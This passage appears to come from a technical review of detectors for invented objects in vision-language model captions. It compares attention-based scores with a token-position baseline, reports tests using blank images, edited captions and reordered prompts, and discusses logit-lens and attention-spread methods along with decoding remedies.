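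Zohrabi and colleagues then removed parts of the detector and measured CHAIR_S again on LLaVA-1.5, averaging over choosing, editing greedy captions and editing randomly sampled ones:

| Version of the detector | Average CHAIR_S |
|---|---|
| Full | 19.4% |
| Without attention in individual heads | 22.0% |
| One network on unbalanced data, without the separate estimate $g$ | 25.8% |
| Without position and repetition | 36.1% |

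Attention mattered most for detection AUROC, but here the ranking is reversed. The detector does nearly as well without attention and much worse without position and repetition.

The cut-off may be part of the explanation. AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks words, but an editor needs a cut-off to decide which words to delete. Without position and repetition, the smaller network gives every word roughly the same high probability of being real, so fewer words fall below the cut-off and more invented objects stay in the caption.

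CHAIR itself may explain the rest, because deleting every object that a caption mentions once, near the end, would lower CHAIR_S even if many of the deleted objects were real. The ablation reports no F1 scores, so it can't show how many real objects each version lost. In one printed example, the original caption describes three laptops on a kitchen counter, and the edited version keeps the first two sentences, about the laptops, and drops everything after them. That edit could be accurate, but a rule that deletes late, single mentions would produce the same one.

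### Whether to hold position fixed

When Simpson's paradox occurs, the right comparison depends on the question. A detector can use the pooled relation between attention and errors as long as new captions resemble the old ones. To decide whether low attention causes models to invent objects, researchers need to know why words late in a caption are less reliable.

Position in the caption may be a confounder, a factor that affects both attention to the image and the rate of invented objects. Suppose the model invents objects because it runs out of things to describe, while its attention to the image falls because the text is getting longer. Attention would then fall as invented objects became more common, without one causing the other. In that case, comparing objects at the same position would be correct, and the *HaloProbe* curves would be evidence against average attention as a cause.

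But the model could also make more mistakes later in the caption because its attention to the image falls as the caption grows. Holding position fixed would then remove the changes in attention that lead to the mistakes. Suppose every early object has an attention of 0.30 and 10% of early objects are invented, while every late object has an attention of 0.10 and 40% are invented. If half of the mentions are early, the pooled averages are 0.22 for real objects and 0.14 for invented ones, yet at any fixed position, real and invented objects have the same attention. We would see these numbers if low attention caused every additional mistake, but also if attention had no effect and the model made more mistakes because it ran out of things to describe.

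Position may also reflect errors that build up over the caption. After attending weakly to the image for several sentences, a model may have written a false sentence that makes the next one likely to be false. Attention at the invented word would then matter less than attention over all the words before it. Attention has decayed by a similar amount for two words at the same position, so matching them hides much of the decay's effect.

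These possibilities weaken the case against attention as a signal, but they don't restore the original case for it. If a word is suspect because it gives the image less attention than other words do, invented objects should give it less than real ones at the same position, since attention varies there. For instance, first mentions give the image more attention than repeats do. Zohrabi and colleagues found almost no gap between real and invented objects in their average measure. The two differ at matched positions in the pattern of attention across heads, but training a network to recognise that pattern doesn't show what the pattern does.

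Zheng and colleagues found that cropping photographs and using fuller prompts made invented objects appear earlier, which suggests that position is a proxy for how much the model has left to describe. If so, matching by position controls for the wrong thing, because at token 60 the model may still have plenty to describe in a crowded street but has nothing left to describe on an empty beach. Their detector scores also show that position is a crude guide to whether a particular object is invented. On LLaVA-1.5, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of the real objects, relative position caught only 4.3% of the invented ones, slightly fewer than the 5% expected from guessing.

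Matching objects by position can't separate these explanations, because the caption's length, the model's attention to the image and the number of objects left to mention all change together as the model writes. Researchers have to change one of them and hold the others constant.

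## Testing detectors with edited captions, blank images and a reordered description

As a model writes a caption, a detector's score responds to a word's position, the photograph and the earlier text together. In an October 2026 study, Chen and colleagues at Princeton University varied these separately by editing captions, replacing photographs with a blank image and having models describe scenes in a different order. They then measured how seven detectors responded. These tests show what a detector's score depends on, but not why a model invents an object.

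They used 5,000 random COCO photographs and six open models: LLaVA-1.5 in its 7B and 13B versions, InstructBLIP-7B, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. The detectors need no training and only one pass through the model:

| Detector | What it measures | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | how improbable the model found the word | high |
| Entropy | how widely the model spread its probability over the vocabulary | high |
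| Internal Confidence | the highest probability the logit lens gives the word at any image token in any layer | low |
| Contextual Lens | the closest match between the word's hidden vector and any image token's | low |
| GLSim | the word's similarity to the end of the prompt, averaged with its similarity to the best-matching image tokens | low |
| SVAR | attention to the image | low |
| PAS | attention to the caption so far | high |

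The top two are black-box detectors, and the other five read the model's internal state. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Internal Confidence and found that it was higher for objects in a photograph than for absent ones. GLSim combines two similarities because each can fail alone. In Park and Li's examples, similarity to the whole scene fails to flag a nonexistent dining table at a birthday party, and similarity to individual patches fails to flag a nonexistent handbag, probably because a motorcycle's leather seat looks like one. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two similarities had AUROCs of 79.3% and 78.8% alone and 83.7% together.

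### Position as a detector

Chen and colleagues compared all seven detectors with a baseline that scores a word only by how many tokens into the caption it first appears. In "A plate of broccoli sits on a table next to a fork", counting one token per word, "broccoli" scores 4 and "fork" scores 12, so the baseline treats "fork" as more likely to be hallucinated. The baseline uses neither the photograph nor anything inside the model. A variant divides the count by the caption's length, so it can't be computed until the caption is finished.

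The table gives the AUROC of the two attention detectors and the two baselines:

| Model | SVAR | PAS | Position | Position divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.1% | 84.0% | 83.4% | 84.7% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.7% | 89.1% | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% | 77.1% | 73.9% | 74.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 81.0% | 78.8% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
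| Gemma 4 E4B | 76.2% | 74.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% |

On the first three models, which all use Vicuna as their language model, attention is not usefully better than counting tokens. Park and Li got 75.2% for SVAR on LLaVA-1.5-13B, so the gap between two implementations of SVAR is larger than the gap between SVAR and position. Word matching may explain some of the difference between implementations. Chen and colleagues found that simpler matching can score the wrong word, for example by mistaking the start of "tablecloth" for "table", and they added checks to prevent this.

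On the three newer models, SVAR is 4 to 5 points ahead of position, and its lead in AUPRC is larger. On Qwen3-VL, SVAR's AUPRC was 50.5%, against 37.2% for position and 20.8% for guessing. The gap widens on Objects365, where Qwen3-VL's invented objects are less reliably late. There, SVAR had an AUROC of 71.5%, against only 56.8% for position. Attention must carry some information about errors in this model that position doesn't.

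Newer training does not consistently produce this advantage, though. On Qwen3.5-9B, a later model from the same family, SVAR had an AUROC of 78.7% and position had 78.3%. SVAR still led in AUPRC, 49.5% to 43.5%.

### Removing or replacing the earlier sentences

A detector can be as accurate as one that uses only an object's position in the caption, without itself relying on position. To test whether a detector depends on position, Chen and colleagues took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later, deleted all the complete sentences before the one that mentioned the object, and recomputed the detector's score for the same word and photograph.

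Deleting the earlier sentences makes the word appear earlier, but it also removes their content. A second version therefore replaced each sentence with a neutral one of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced," which changes the content but keeps the word in nearly the same position. If deleting the sentences lowers a word's suspicion score by 1.00 and replacing them lowers it by 0.07, the change in content accounts for 7% of the drop and position for the other 93%.

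The table shows the share of each detector's drop that Chen and colleagues attribute to position on LLaVA-1.5-13B:

| Detector | Share of the drop due to position |
|---|---|
| PAS | 98% |
| SVAR | 93% |
| GLSim | 67% |
| Contextual Lens | 20% |

Internal Confidence did not change, because it is computed only from the image tokens, which come before the caption and can't attend to it. After the edits, the black-box detectors rated the word as more likely to be hallucinated or hardly changed their scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that a word is harder to predict with less relevant text before it.

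The PAS result follows almost directly from the definition of PAS, which sums attention over the caption's tokens, so deleting most of them leaves less to sum. The SVAR result is more informative about the model. Earlier measurements of falling image attention did not separate the length of a caption from what a model tends to write late in it. Here the word and the photograph stay the same, and the image's share of attention depends mainly on how much text comes before the word and very little on the content of that text.

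The test can't show which effect of the text is responsible. Deleting sentences reduces the number of tokens competing for attention, shortens the distance to the image and removes full stops that may act as summary tokens. The replacement sentences keep all three roughly the same.

The 93% describes how far the scores move when the caption gets shorter, but a detector's accuracy depends on how scores differ between words. Suppose a real and an invented object both appear at token 60, with image attention of 0.14 and 0.10. If deleting the earlier text raises both values by 0.10, position accounts for the entire shift but not for the 0.04 gap between the two words. The finding is therefore compatible with *HaloProbe*, whose network could still separate real from invented objects at matched positions by reading individual attention heads.

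Gemini wrote the neutral sentences, and the final pool contained only eight, so a long caption could repeat one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the sentences still hold some information. They got similar results for SVAR and PAS on the other models, but found less direct dependence on position in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

### A blank grey image

Chen and colleagues then replaced each photograph with a plain grey image, keeping the caption and its labels. A detector that relies on the photograph should do no better than chance at telling real objects from invented ones in this test, because the grey image contains no objects.

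With blank images, negative log-likelihood, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below in AUPRC on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Contextual Lens and GLSim ended just above chance, while SVAR and PAS barely changed. The image's share of attention separated real objects from hallucinated ones about as well with a blank image as with the original.

This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of either detector. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues present PAS as a sign that the model has stopped using the image. With a grey image, the model cannot base any word on the photograph, so real and invented objects should look equally ungrounded, but PAS still separated them.

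The choice of layer probably explains part of this for PAS, which reads the first layer on both LLaVA models and InstructBLIP. That explanation doesn't apply to SVAR on LLaVA, because SVAR reads layers 5 to 18, where the model uses the image most.

Some of the signal could come from the caption, which the model generated from the real photograph. The overall AUPRC could also stay the same even if the scores of individual words changed. The test therefore shows that SVAR doesn't need the photograph to perform well on this model, but it doesn't show that the photograph never affects its scores.

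With the grey image, SVAR and PAS also kept their performance on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but SVAR got worse on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and PAS got worse on InternVL2. A drop is harder to interpret than no drop, because a uniform grey image is unlike most of what these models saw in training and might disturb attention for that reason alone. Still, SVAR's drop on Qwen3-VL fits its lead over position on that model. On Qwen3.5-9B, where that lead nearly disappears in AUROC, SVAR was also less sensitive to the image.

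### Errors from language and errors from the image

Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to classify the errors. For each invented object, they gave the model the grey image and the part of the caption before the object's name, then checked which word it predicted next. If it predicted the same word, they classed the error as language-based, since the photograph wasn't needed to produce it. They classed all other errors as image-sensitive. The method is close to Liu and colleagues' test of text inertia, except that the model gets a grey image instead of no image.

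On LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five internal detectors beat the black-box detectors on the language-based errors, by 12 to 24 points of AUPRC. On the image-sensitive errors, the black-box detectors matched the best internal detector and beat some of the others by up to 11 points. On Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, the black-box detectors outperformed all five.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the internal detectors' advantage comes from language-based errors. Part of that advantage may come from how the researchers sorted the errors. The model usually assigns a high probability to a word that it predicts even without the photograph, and negative log-likelihood gives probable words a low hallucination score. Sorting errors this way therefore groups together those that black-box detectors are most likely to miss.

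The image-sensitive group is also mixed. It should contain objects the model misrecognised, but may include words that changed only because a grey image is so unusual. Chen and colleagues accept this and base their main claim on the language-based group. They also found that SVAR and PAS detected image-sensitive errors better than chance, but do not explain why.

### Describing the smallest objects first

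Chen and colleagues suggest that position predicts errors in ordinary captions partly because models mention large, obvious objects first and small ones later, and small objects are harder to recognise. If so, changing the order should break the link between position and error. They therefore asked the models to describe the smallest, least obvious or hardest-to-see things first and the prominent objects afterwards. Someone who relies on a model to describe their surroundings might well make such a request.

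To keep the comparison fair, they mainly scored objects that a model mentioned for the same photograph under both prompts. Whether a fork is in the picture doesn't depend on the prompt, so both conditions contain the same real and invented objects. Any change in a detector's performance must come from its scores, not from a different mix of objects.

With the new prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated objects much earlier in its captions. Position did no better than the black-box detectors, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim now ranked above them.

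This test is the most damaging to the attention detectors because it involves no deleted sentences or grey images. The model writes its own caption for a real photograph, and only the user's request changes. A program that flagged words by SVAR on this model would be of little use for such captions, however well it did on ordinary ones.

The collapse was similar on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. SVAR and PAS also got worse on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, but their decline relative to the other detectors was smaller. Chen and colleagues expect some other prompt or task would make the detectors fail on these models too, though they did not find one. Alternatively, attention may hold up better on these models because it carries a signal other than position, as the Objects365 result for Qwen3-VL suggests.

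### Combining the detectors

If detectors respond to different things, a combination should beat any one of them. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple model that learns a weight for each score, on 5,000 COCO training images and tested it on the usual 5,000. They started with position and added the detectors in groups, beginning with those that depend on position most. These are the results on LLaVA-1.5-13B:

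| Scores included | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 51% |
| + SVAR and PAS | 53% |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 61% |
| + Internal Confidence | 66% |
| + negative log-likelihood and entropy | 71% |

The full combination is 20 points above position alone, and its AUROC is 89%, an improvement of 6 points. SVAR and PAS contribute almost nothing, and Chen and colleagues conclude that on this model they add no useful information beyond position. The order of the steps strengthens that conclusion. SVAR and PAS were added early, so any improvement from information they share with later detectors was counted as theirs.

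The 20-point gain would shrink to about 15 points over a stronger baseline, position divided by caption length, which had an AUPRC of 56.3% on this model by itself. The black-box detectors contribute surprisingly much for methods that scored worst alone, probably because they catch errors that the others miss.

On Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, adding SVAR and PAS to position raised AUPRC substantially, and the black-box detectors helped less. On Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, adding more detectors after Contextual Lens and GLSim brought little improvement. The best combination therefore has to be worked out for each model.

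In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had one model write the captions and another compute the scores. GLSim did worst when Qwen3-VL computed the scores, whichever model had written the captions, and Contextual Lens did worst with Gemma 4. This also suggests that a detector's failure on a given model depends more on that model's internal vectors than on its captioning style.

Combining signals also helps outside captioning. Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) report in *EnsemHalDet* that an ensemble of detectors using different internal signals outperformed single detectors on several sets of questions about images.

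### How far the findings extend

All the labels come from CHAIR, which ignores context. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each caption and remove words that didn't refer to an object in the picture. This removed 10–15% of the objects for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, but didn't change the detectors' relative performance or their responses to the tests. Claude did not see the photographs, so this check can't correct labels that are wrong because the annotators missed an object.

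Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis with random sampling instead of greedy decoding, over three runs, and with a prompt that asked for the most obvious objects first. The trends held, but the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the new prompt are weak evidence. They match the original results to the last printed digit in AUROC and AUPRC for all seven detectors and both baselines, and the rate of invented objects is also identical. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is insensitive to the wording, but a reworded prompt would normally change at least some of 5,000 captions, so the row may repeat the results of the original run.

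The study covers only captions and only invented objects, not wrong colours or wrong relations between objects. It also leaves out detectors that learn from labelled examples, such as a network trained on every attention head, which might use attention in ways that a plain sum cannot.

The main text shows results from LLaVA-1.5-13B for nearly every test, and most of the exceptions are in the appendix. There is strong evidence that attention detectors rely on position and ignore the photograph for that model, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. On Qwen3-VL, SVAR clearly outperforms position and responds to the image, so a detector's reliance on position has to be measured separately for each model.

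## Where the attention lands and what those regions encode

SVAR and PAS measure how much attention a word gives, but not which image patches receive it. SVAR would give the same score to two words that each put 12% of their attention on the image, even if one focused on a bus and the other spread its attention over sky and pavement. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that real and invented objects differ in what the attended patches encode, not in how much attention the image gets.

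### Equal attention in the later layers

Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs and tracked the image's share of attention across layers. For words that don't name objects, the share was low after the first two layers. For object words, it started high, dropped in layers 3 to 19, peaked in layers 20 to 27 (which they call the image-attention stage) and then fell again. In that stage, they found no systematic difference between real and invented objects. For example, the attention for a real "chair" and an invented "bowl" settled on specific regions in much the same way.

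They got the same result on three other models, each with its own range of layers: 22 to 29 in LLaVA-1.5-13B, 19 to 29 in Shikra and 15 to 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B. They conclude that too little attention to the image does not cause object hallucination.

This result and Jiang and colleagues' finding of clearly higher image attention for real objects can both be right, because the two groups measured different layers. Jiang and colleagues number layers from 0 and Wang and colleagues from 1, so SVAR's layers 5 to 18 are layers 6 to 19 in Wang and colleagues' numbering, just before the image-attention stage begins. That stage matches layers 19 to 26 in Jiang and colleagues' numbering, which they had already separated out as the stage where the model turns visual information into words.

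The data don't fully support the conclusion about causes. A model could gather too little information from the image in layers 6 to 19 and still attend to it normally in later layers. The earlier gap isn't good evidence that the model gathers too little, either, since much of the gap comes from where the words appear in the caption.

Wang and colleagues also compare the attention curves across all layers and call them highly similar for real and invented objects. But they plot the curves on a scale from 0 to 1, where the gap that Jiang and colleagues found, which averages about three percentage points per layer, would be hard to see.

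The sample is probably large enough to support the finding of no difference in the later layers. Jiang and colleagues' 2,000 captions contained 1,842 invented object words, so 500 captions should contain more than 400. A gap as large as the one SVAR relies on, about 0.9 standard deviations, would have been detectable. But equal averages can hide differences between heads. Jiang and colleagues trained a network on the separate heads of these eight layers, and it reached an AUROC of 87%.

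### Reading and masking the attended regions

Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image tokens that received the most attention from each object word in layers 20 to 27, to see what those tokens encode. For a real suitcase, the lens produced fragments such as "suit" and "lug" (from "luggage"). For a hallucinated cell phone, the most attended patches showed a blurry spot on the ground, and the lens didn't produce "phone" or anything close to it.

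They then tested whether the invented word depended on those patches. For each invented object, they averaged its attention over the image-attention stage, covered the most attended patches in the photograph with a plain colour, and had the model write a new caption. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the invented object disappeared from about two thirds of the new captions. In the remaining third, the model attended to other patches and still mentioned the object.

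They call the first group "visual uncertainty" and the second "contextual prior". Their supplement gives examples of both:

| Invented object | Where the attention went | Logit lens reading | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| handbag | folds of clothing, small shadows | "bottle" | gone |
| bicycle | distant grass or blurry texture | "truck" or "motor" | gone |
| microwave | a vent in a kitchen | "vent" | still mentioned |
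| chair | a lamp in a bedroom | "lamp" | still mentioned |

In the last two rows, the model's vectors encode the attended region correctly, but the model names a different object. More attention to the same region would probably not correct this error. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to attend to some region before it names an object, even when the word comes from the language prior. They report that the lens often reads the region correctly in this group, but they give no percentage.

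The two-thirds figure is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues describe no control that masks an equal number of randomly chosen patches. Any change to the photograph can change the caption, and when Zheng and colleagues only reworded the request, about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one of five responses. Some of the objects that disappeared after masking might therefore have disappeared after any small change.

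The new captions also change more than the invented object. For the photograph with the "bicycle", the model no longer mentioned a parked car. For a photograph of a cat drinking from a bathroom tap, Shikra dropped the invented bottles but added several toothbrushes.

If an object stays in the caption after masking, the language prior isn't necessarily responsible. Wang and colleagues' detector reads three image tokens per word. A mask of the same size covers only three of the 576 patches, so the model could still misread a neighbouring patch of the same ambiguous shape.

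### A detector and two remedies

Wang and colleagues built a detector, the Logit-Lens Consistency Check, that uses the mismatch between region and word. It first selects nouns whose attention to the image averages more than 15% in the image-attention stage. For each noun, it decodes the three most attended image tokens with the logit lens. If any decoded word is close enough in meaning to the noun, according to the dictionary database WordNet, the detector accepts the object as real. Otherwise it flags the object as hallucinated.

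The table compares it with three other detectors on captions of 500 COCO images by LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty Score | 59.7% | 64.2% | 61.8% |
| Internal Confidence | 67.2% | 69.1% | 68.1% |
| SVAR | 65.0% | 72.2% | 68.4% |
| Consistency check | 78.7% | 79.6% | 79.3% |

Increasing the number of image tokens from one to five raises precision from 58.8% to 81.2% but lowers recall from 85.1% to 66.9%. With only one token, the detector flags many real objects because their single reading doesn't match. Three tokens gave the best F1, and Wang and colleagues use that setting for the comparison above, which may favour their detector slightly.

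They don't control for position in the caption, but the check should be less sensitive to it than SVAR is. The image tokens come before the caption, so their vectors and the lens outputs for them don't change as the caption grows. The word's attention affects only which tokens are chosen.

The check requires a model whose image tokens the lens can decode. It did worse on the other three models, with F1 scores of 76.3% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, 71.9% on Shikra and 70.0% on Qwen2-VL-7B. In Qwen2-VL, the lens produced meaningful words only in the last one or two layers.

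Each type of error has its own remedy. For a flagged object, the program covers the attended patches and has the model write the caption again. If the object is still there, the program changes how the model chooses that word. It combines two sets of logits, $z_{\text{region}}$, which the lens reads from the most attended image token, and $z_{\text{masked}}$, which the model produces for the masked photograph:

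$$p = \text{softmax}\big((1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{region}} + \alpha\, z_{\text{masked}}\big)$$

The best setting was $\alpha = 0$, which discards the model's own prediction and writes the lens reading from the region instead. In one kitchen caption, this replaced the invented microwave with "a ventilation system". Another caption, which had mentioned two benches in a car park, now mentioned "two Hinweis signs" (*Hinweis* is German for "notice"), probably because the program copied a raw lens reading into the sentence.

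Wang and colleagues tested the remedies separately and together on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Remedy | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 20.4% |
| Masking only | 34.2% | 13.9% |
| Lens reading only | 40.8% | 16.4% |
| Both | 26.8% | 10.0% |

The two remedies together do better than either alone, which supports the idea that there are two kinds of error. With masking alone, CHAIR_I fell by about a third. It should have fallen by roughly half if the detector finds about 80% of the invented objects and masking removes two thirds of those. The difference could be due to new invented objects in the rewritten captions or a true removal rate below two thirds.

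The method seems to reduce hallucinations without making the model mention fewer real objects. On AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with detailed object annotations, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with a hallucination fell from 32.0% to 14.7%, while the share of real objects mentioned barely changed (51.0% before, 51.2% after). On the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 31.4% to 24.0%. A method that amplifies attention to the image without checking what the attended regions contain did almost as well on that model, at 24.7%.

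### High attention and a wrong "yes"

In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether the cricket bat in a photograph was under the batter's body. The model wrongly answered yes, with a probability of 58%. "Yes" overtook "no" in the intermediate layers, while image attention was still high, and image attention peaked at the layer that produced the wrong answer. If a shortage of attention to the image caused such errors, image attention should have been low at that layer.

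This is a single example about the location of a real object, not an invented one. It shows that high image attention and a confident error can occur together, but not how often.

Cao and colleagues also report averages over the yes-or-no hallucination questions in the MME benchmark that the model got wrong. For each question, they read off the answer that each layer favoured. The layer with the most image attention favoured the correct answer in only 7.7% of cases. But the model's final answer is wrong for every question in this sample, so any layer that usually agrees with it will have low accuracy. To link high attention with errors, we would need the same figure for questions that the model got right.

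One proposed measure, Laplacian energy, describes the structure of the attention instead of its amount. It arranges the weights on the image tokens in a grid that matches the photograph. For each patch, it adds the weights of the four neighbours and subtracts four times the patch's own weight, so a patch in a smooth area of the grid scores zero. The energy is the square root of the sum of the squared scores, averaged over the heads in the layer.

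Here is the energy for several invented patterns with the same total weight of 0.12, all away from the edge of the picture:

| Pattern | Laplacian energy |
|---|---|
| One patch with 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Two separate patches with 0.06 each | 0.38 |
| Two touching patches with 0.06 each | 0.29 |
| Four separate patches with 0.03 each | 0.27 |
| Four patches in a square block with 0.03 each | 0.15 |

For a given number of patches, energy is higher when the patches are apart, which fits Cao and colleagues' view that high energy reflects fragmented attention. But the most focused pattern has the highest energy, so energy could also be high when the model's attention is concentrated on one small object. Energy also depends on the amount of attention, because doubling every weight doubles the energy.

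In the cricket example, the highest-energy layer came just as "yes" began its steady rise, and the lowest-energy layer was the only one at that depth where "no" ranked first. The lowest-energy layer favoured the correct answer on 43% of the MME questions that the model got wrong. Cao and colleagues interpret this as the model briefly recovering the truth. But random guessing on yes-or-no questions would be right half the time, so 43% may mean only that neither answer is clearly favoured at this layer.

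Better evidence comes from their decoder, LaSCD, which subtracts a fraction of the highest-energy layer's logits from the final ones. On LLaVA-1.5, it lowered CHAIR_S from 50.0% to 40.6% with almost no change in average caption length (100.0, against 100.6). Choosing the layer by total image attention instead gave 48.0%, and choosing it by the entropy of the attention gave 45.6%. Always using layer 20 gave 45.4%, so about half of the improvement doesn't require measuring attention.

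### How widely the attention spreads

Summing attention over the whole image can also mislead. In *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026), Nguyen, Ho and colleagues argue that an invented object may have a high SVAR because its token attends weakly to many unrelated patches, even though no single region supports it. They captioned 4,000 COCO images with LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B and had GPT-4o label the object words.

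Their attention dispersion score (ADS) averages a word's attention over the heads of a layer and keeps the 10% of patches with the highest weights. It joins neighbouring patches into blobs and discards the small ones. If $m$ is the attention on the remaining blobs and $\hat{H}$ is the entropy of the attention outside the top 10%, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

$$\text{ADS} = (1 - m)\,\hat{H}$$

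If the blobs receive 0.06 of the attention for "broccoli" and the background entropy is 0.85, the score is (1 − 0.06) × 0.85, or 0.80. If "fork" has only 0.02 of its attention on its blobs and a background entropy of 0.95, its score is 0.93, so the detector treats it as more likely to be a hallucination.

The formula doesn't fully separate how attention is spread over the image from how much attention the image gets. It uses the raw weights for $m$, so $m$ can't exceed the image's total share of attention, which averages about 12% for real objects in LLaVA-1.5's middle layers. That share shrinks as the caption grows, which raises the score for words late in the caption. Nguyen and colleagues don't control for position.

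Their second measure, cross-modal grounding consistency (CGC), compares the word's hidden vector with the vectors of the image tokens and averages the highest similarities. It closely resembles Contextual Lens. When Chen and colleagues edited captions, they attributed only 20% of the resulting drop for Contextual Lens to position.

They trained classifiers on the values from every layer. The table gives the AUROC of each measure, along with two results for a network that they trained on SVAR's features:

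| Model | ADS | CGC | Both | SVAR, main comparison | SVAR, supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86% | 84% | 92% | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93% | 93% | 95% | 68% | 88% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 90% | 93% | 94% | 87% | 86% |

The advantage over SVAR on LLaVA-1.5 is 17 points with one baseline and 7 with the other. In the supplement, adding ADS and CGC to SVAR's features raised AUROC by only 2 to 4 points, so they carry some information that SVAR lacks, but probably less than the main comparison suggests.

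On POPE's yes-or-no questions, their detector had an AUROC of 75%, while SVAR's was 37%, worse than guessing. Only 217 of the 3,556 answers were wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues found that attention was scattered for invented objects, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it settled on specific regions. The difference may again depend on the layer. ADS separated real from invented objects best in the early and middle layers. On LLaVA-1.5, its AUROC was 72% with layers 6 to 12 alone and 68% with layers 19 to 24. For an absent object, a model's attention could be spread widely at first and then settle on the closest match.

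*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) measures how widely a word's attention spreads across objects by computing its entropy over segmented regions of the image. Patch-level scores can make attention look spread out even when it stays entirely on one object, because a large object such as a bus covers many patches.

### Sinks among the image tokens

Some image tokens act as attention sinks, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute many of SVAR's mistakes to them. If a sink received the same share of attention from every word, it would add a constant to every score and leave the ranking unchanged. A sink harms the ranking when its share varies between words for reasons unrelated to the image.

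Sinks are a bigger problem for methods that pick out the most attended patches. If two of the three tokens that the consistency check reads are sinks, the lens has only one useful token to compare with the word. If all three are, the check will probably flag a real object as invented. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sinks may add noise to their method. Zohrabi and colleagues suspected that sinks explained the high attention they found to the top 20 patches for invented objects.

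Nguyen and colleagues remove sinks by discarding small blobs, on the assumption that a sink is an isolated patch while an object covers several adjacent ones. This also discards a real fork that covers only one or two patches, and it keeps sinks that happen to lie side by side. Keeping more patches lets more sinks through. In a test on LLaVA-1.5, the AUROC of the detector that combines ADS and CGC fell from 83.9% to 79.8% when ADS kept the top 30% of patches instead of the top 10%. (Both figures are below the 92% in the table above, so the set-up was probably different.)

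### Disagreement between heads

All of these measures except Laplacian energy average the heads first, which hides whether the heads attend to the same place. Suppose an image has two patches and a layer has two heads:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads look at different patches | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
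| Both heads are undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both heads look at patch 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 |

The entropy of the average is the same in the first two rows, although the heads behave differently. The last column is the KL divergence of each head from the mean of all heads, averaged over heads. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure.

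They first compared attention entropy on COCO captions, mainly from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and found it was higher for invented objects than for real ones (p < 0.01). Their formula uses the raw attention weights on the image, so entropy rises with total attention as well as with its spread. Real objects tend to have the higher total in the middle layers, so the higher entropy of invented objects probably reflects wider spread. The entropy values formed one cluster for real objects but two clusters with a long tail for invented objects, so "scattered" may not describe the attention for every invented object.

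Li and colleagues then sorted the words by how much the heads disagreed and divided them into groups. In groups with more disagreement, the model was less certain of its next word and a larger share of the objects were invented. They report this trend but no detection score for it, so it can't be compared directly with SVAR or ADS. Their detection curves are for another measure, the gap between the highest attention on text and the highest on the image. Averaging over many words doesn't control for position, and the same study found that invented objects cluster late in the caption. If disagreement also grows as the caption gets longer, position could explain some of the trend.

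In an example from *SAKED*, the heads of one layer largely attended to the same region for a real "bus" but to scattered regions for hallucinated "people".

Li and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why disagreement between heads should hurt. It bounds the model's Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random labels, and the bound is lowest when all heads have parameter matrices of equal size. But such heads can still attend to opposite corners of an image, so the theorem doesn't apply to the disagreement that Li and colleagues measured.

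The direction of these signals may also depend on the task. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) examined six attention measures in individual heads and found that, for most of them, a high value went with hallucination in some heads and correct output in others. For image attention, the direction reversed between POPE questions and COCO captions, and the layers with the strongest effect differed between models. The paper concludes that the information is in the pattern across heads. The networks that Jiang and colleagues and Zohrabi and colleagues trained on separate heads also suggest this.

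Li and colleagues' remedy, AFIP, is meant to make the heads' attention to the image more similar. It finds the heads that respond most strongly to the image, averages the magnitudes of their scores for each image token, subtracts a penalty where those heads differ, and adds the result to every head's score before the softmax. A second term adds image scores from earlier steps. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 55.4% to 16.8% and precision rose from 74.0% to 91.3%, though the main comparison doesn't include recall. Adding a positive number to the image tokens' scores raises the image's total share of attention, so the improvement could come from more attention to the image, closer agreement between heads, or both.

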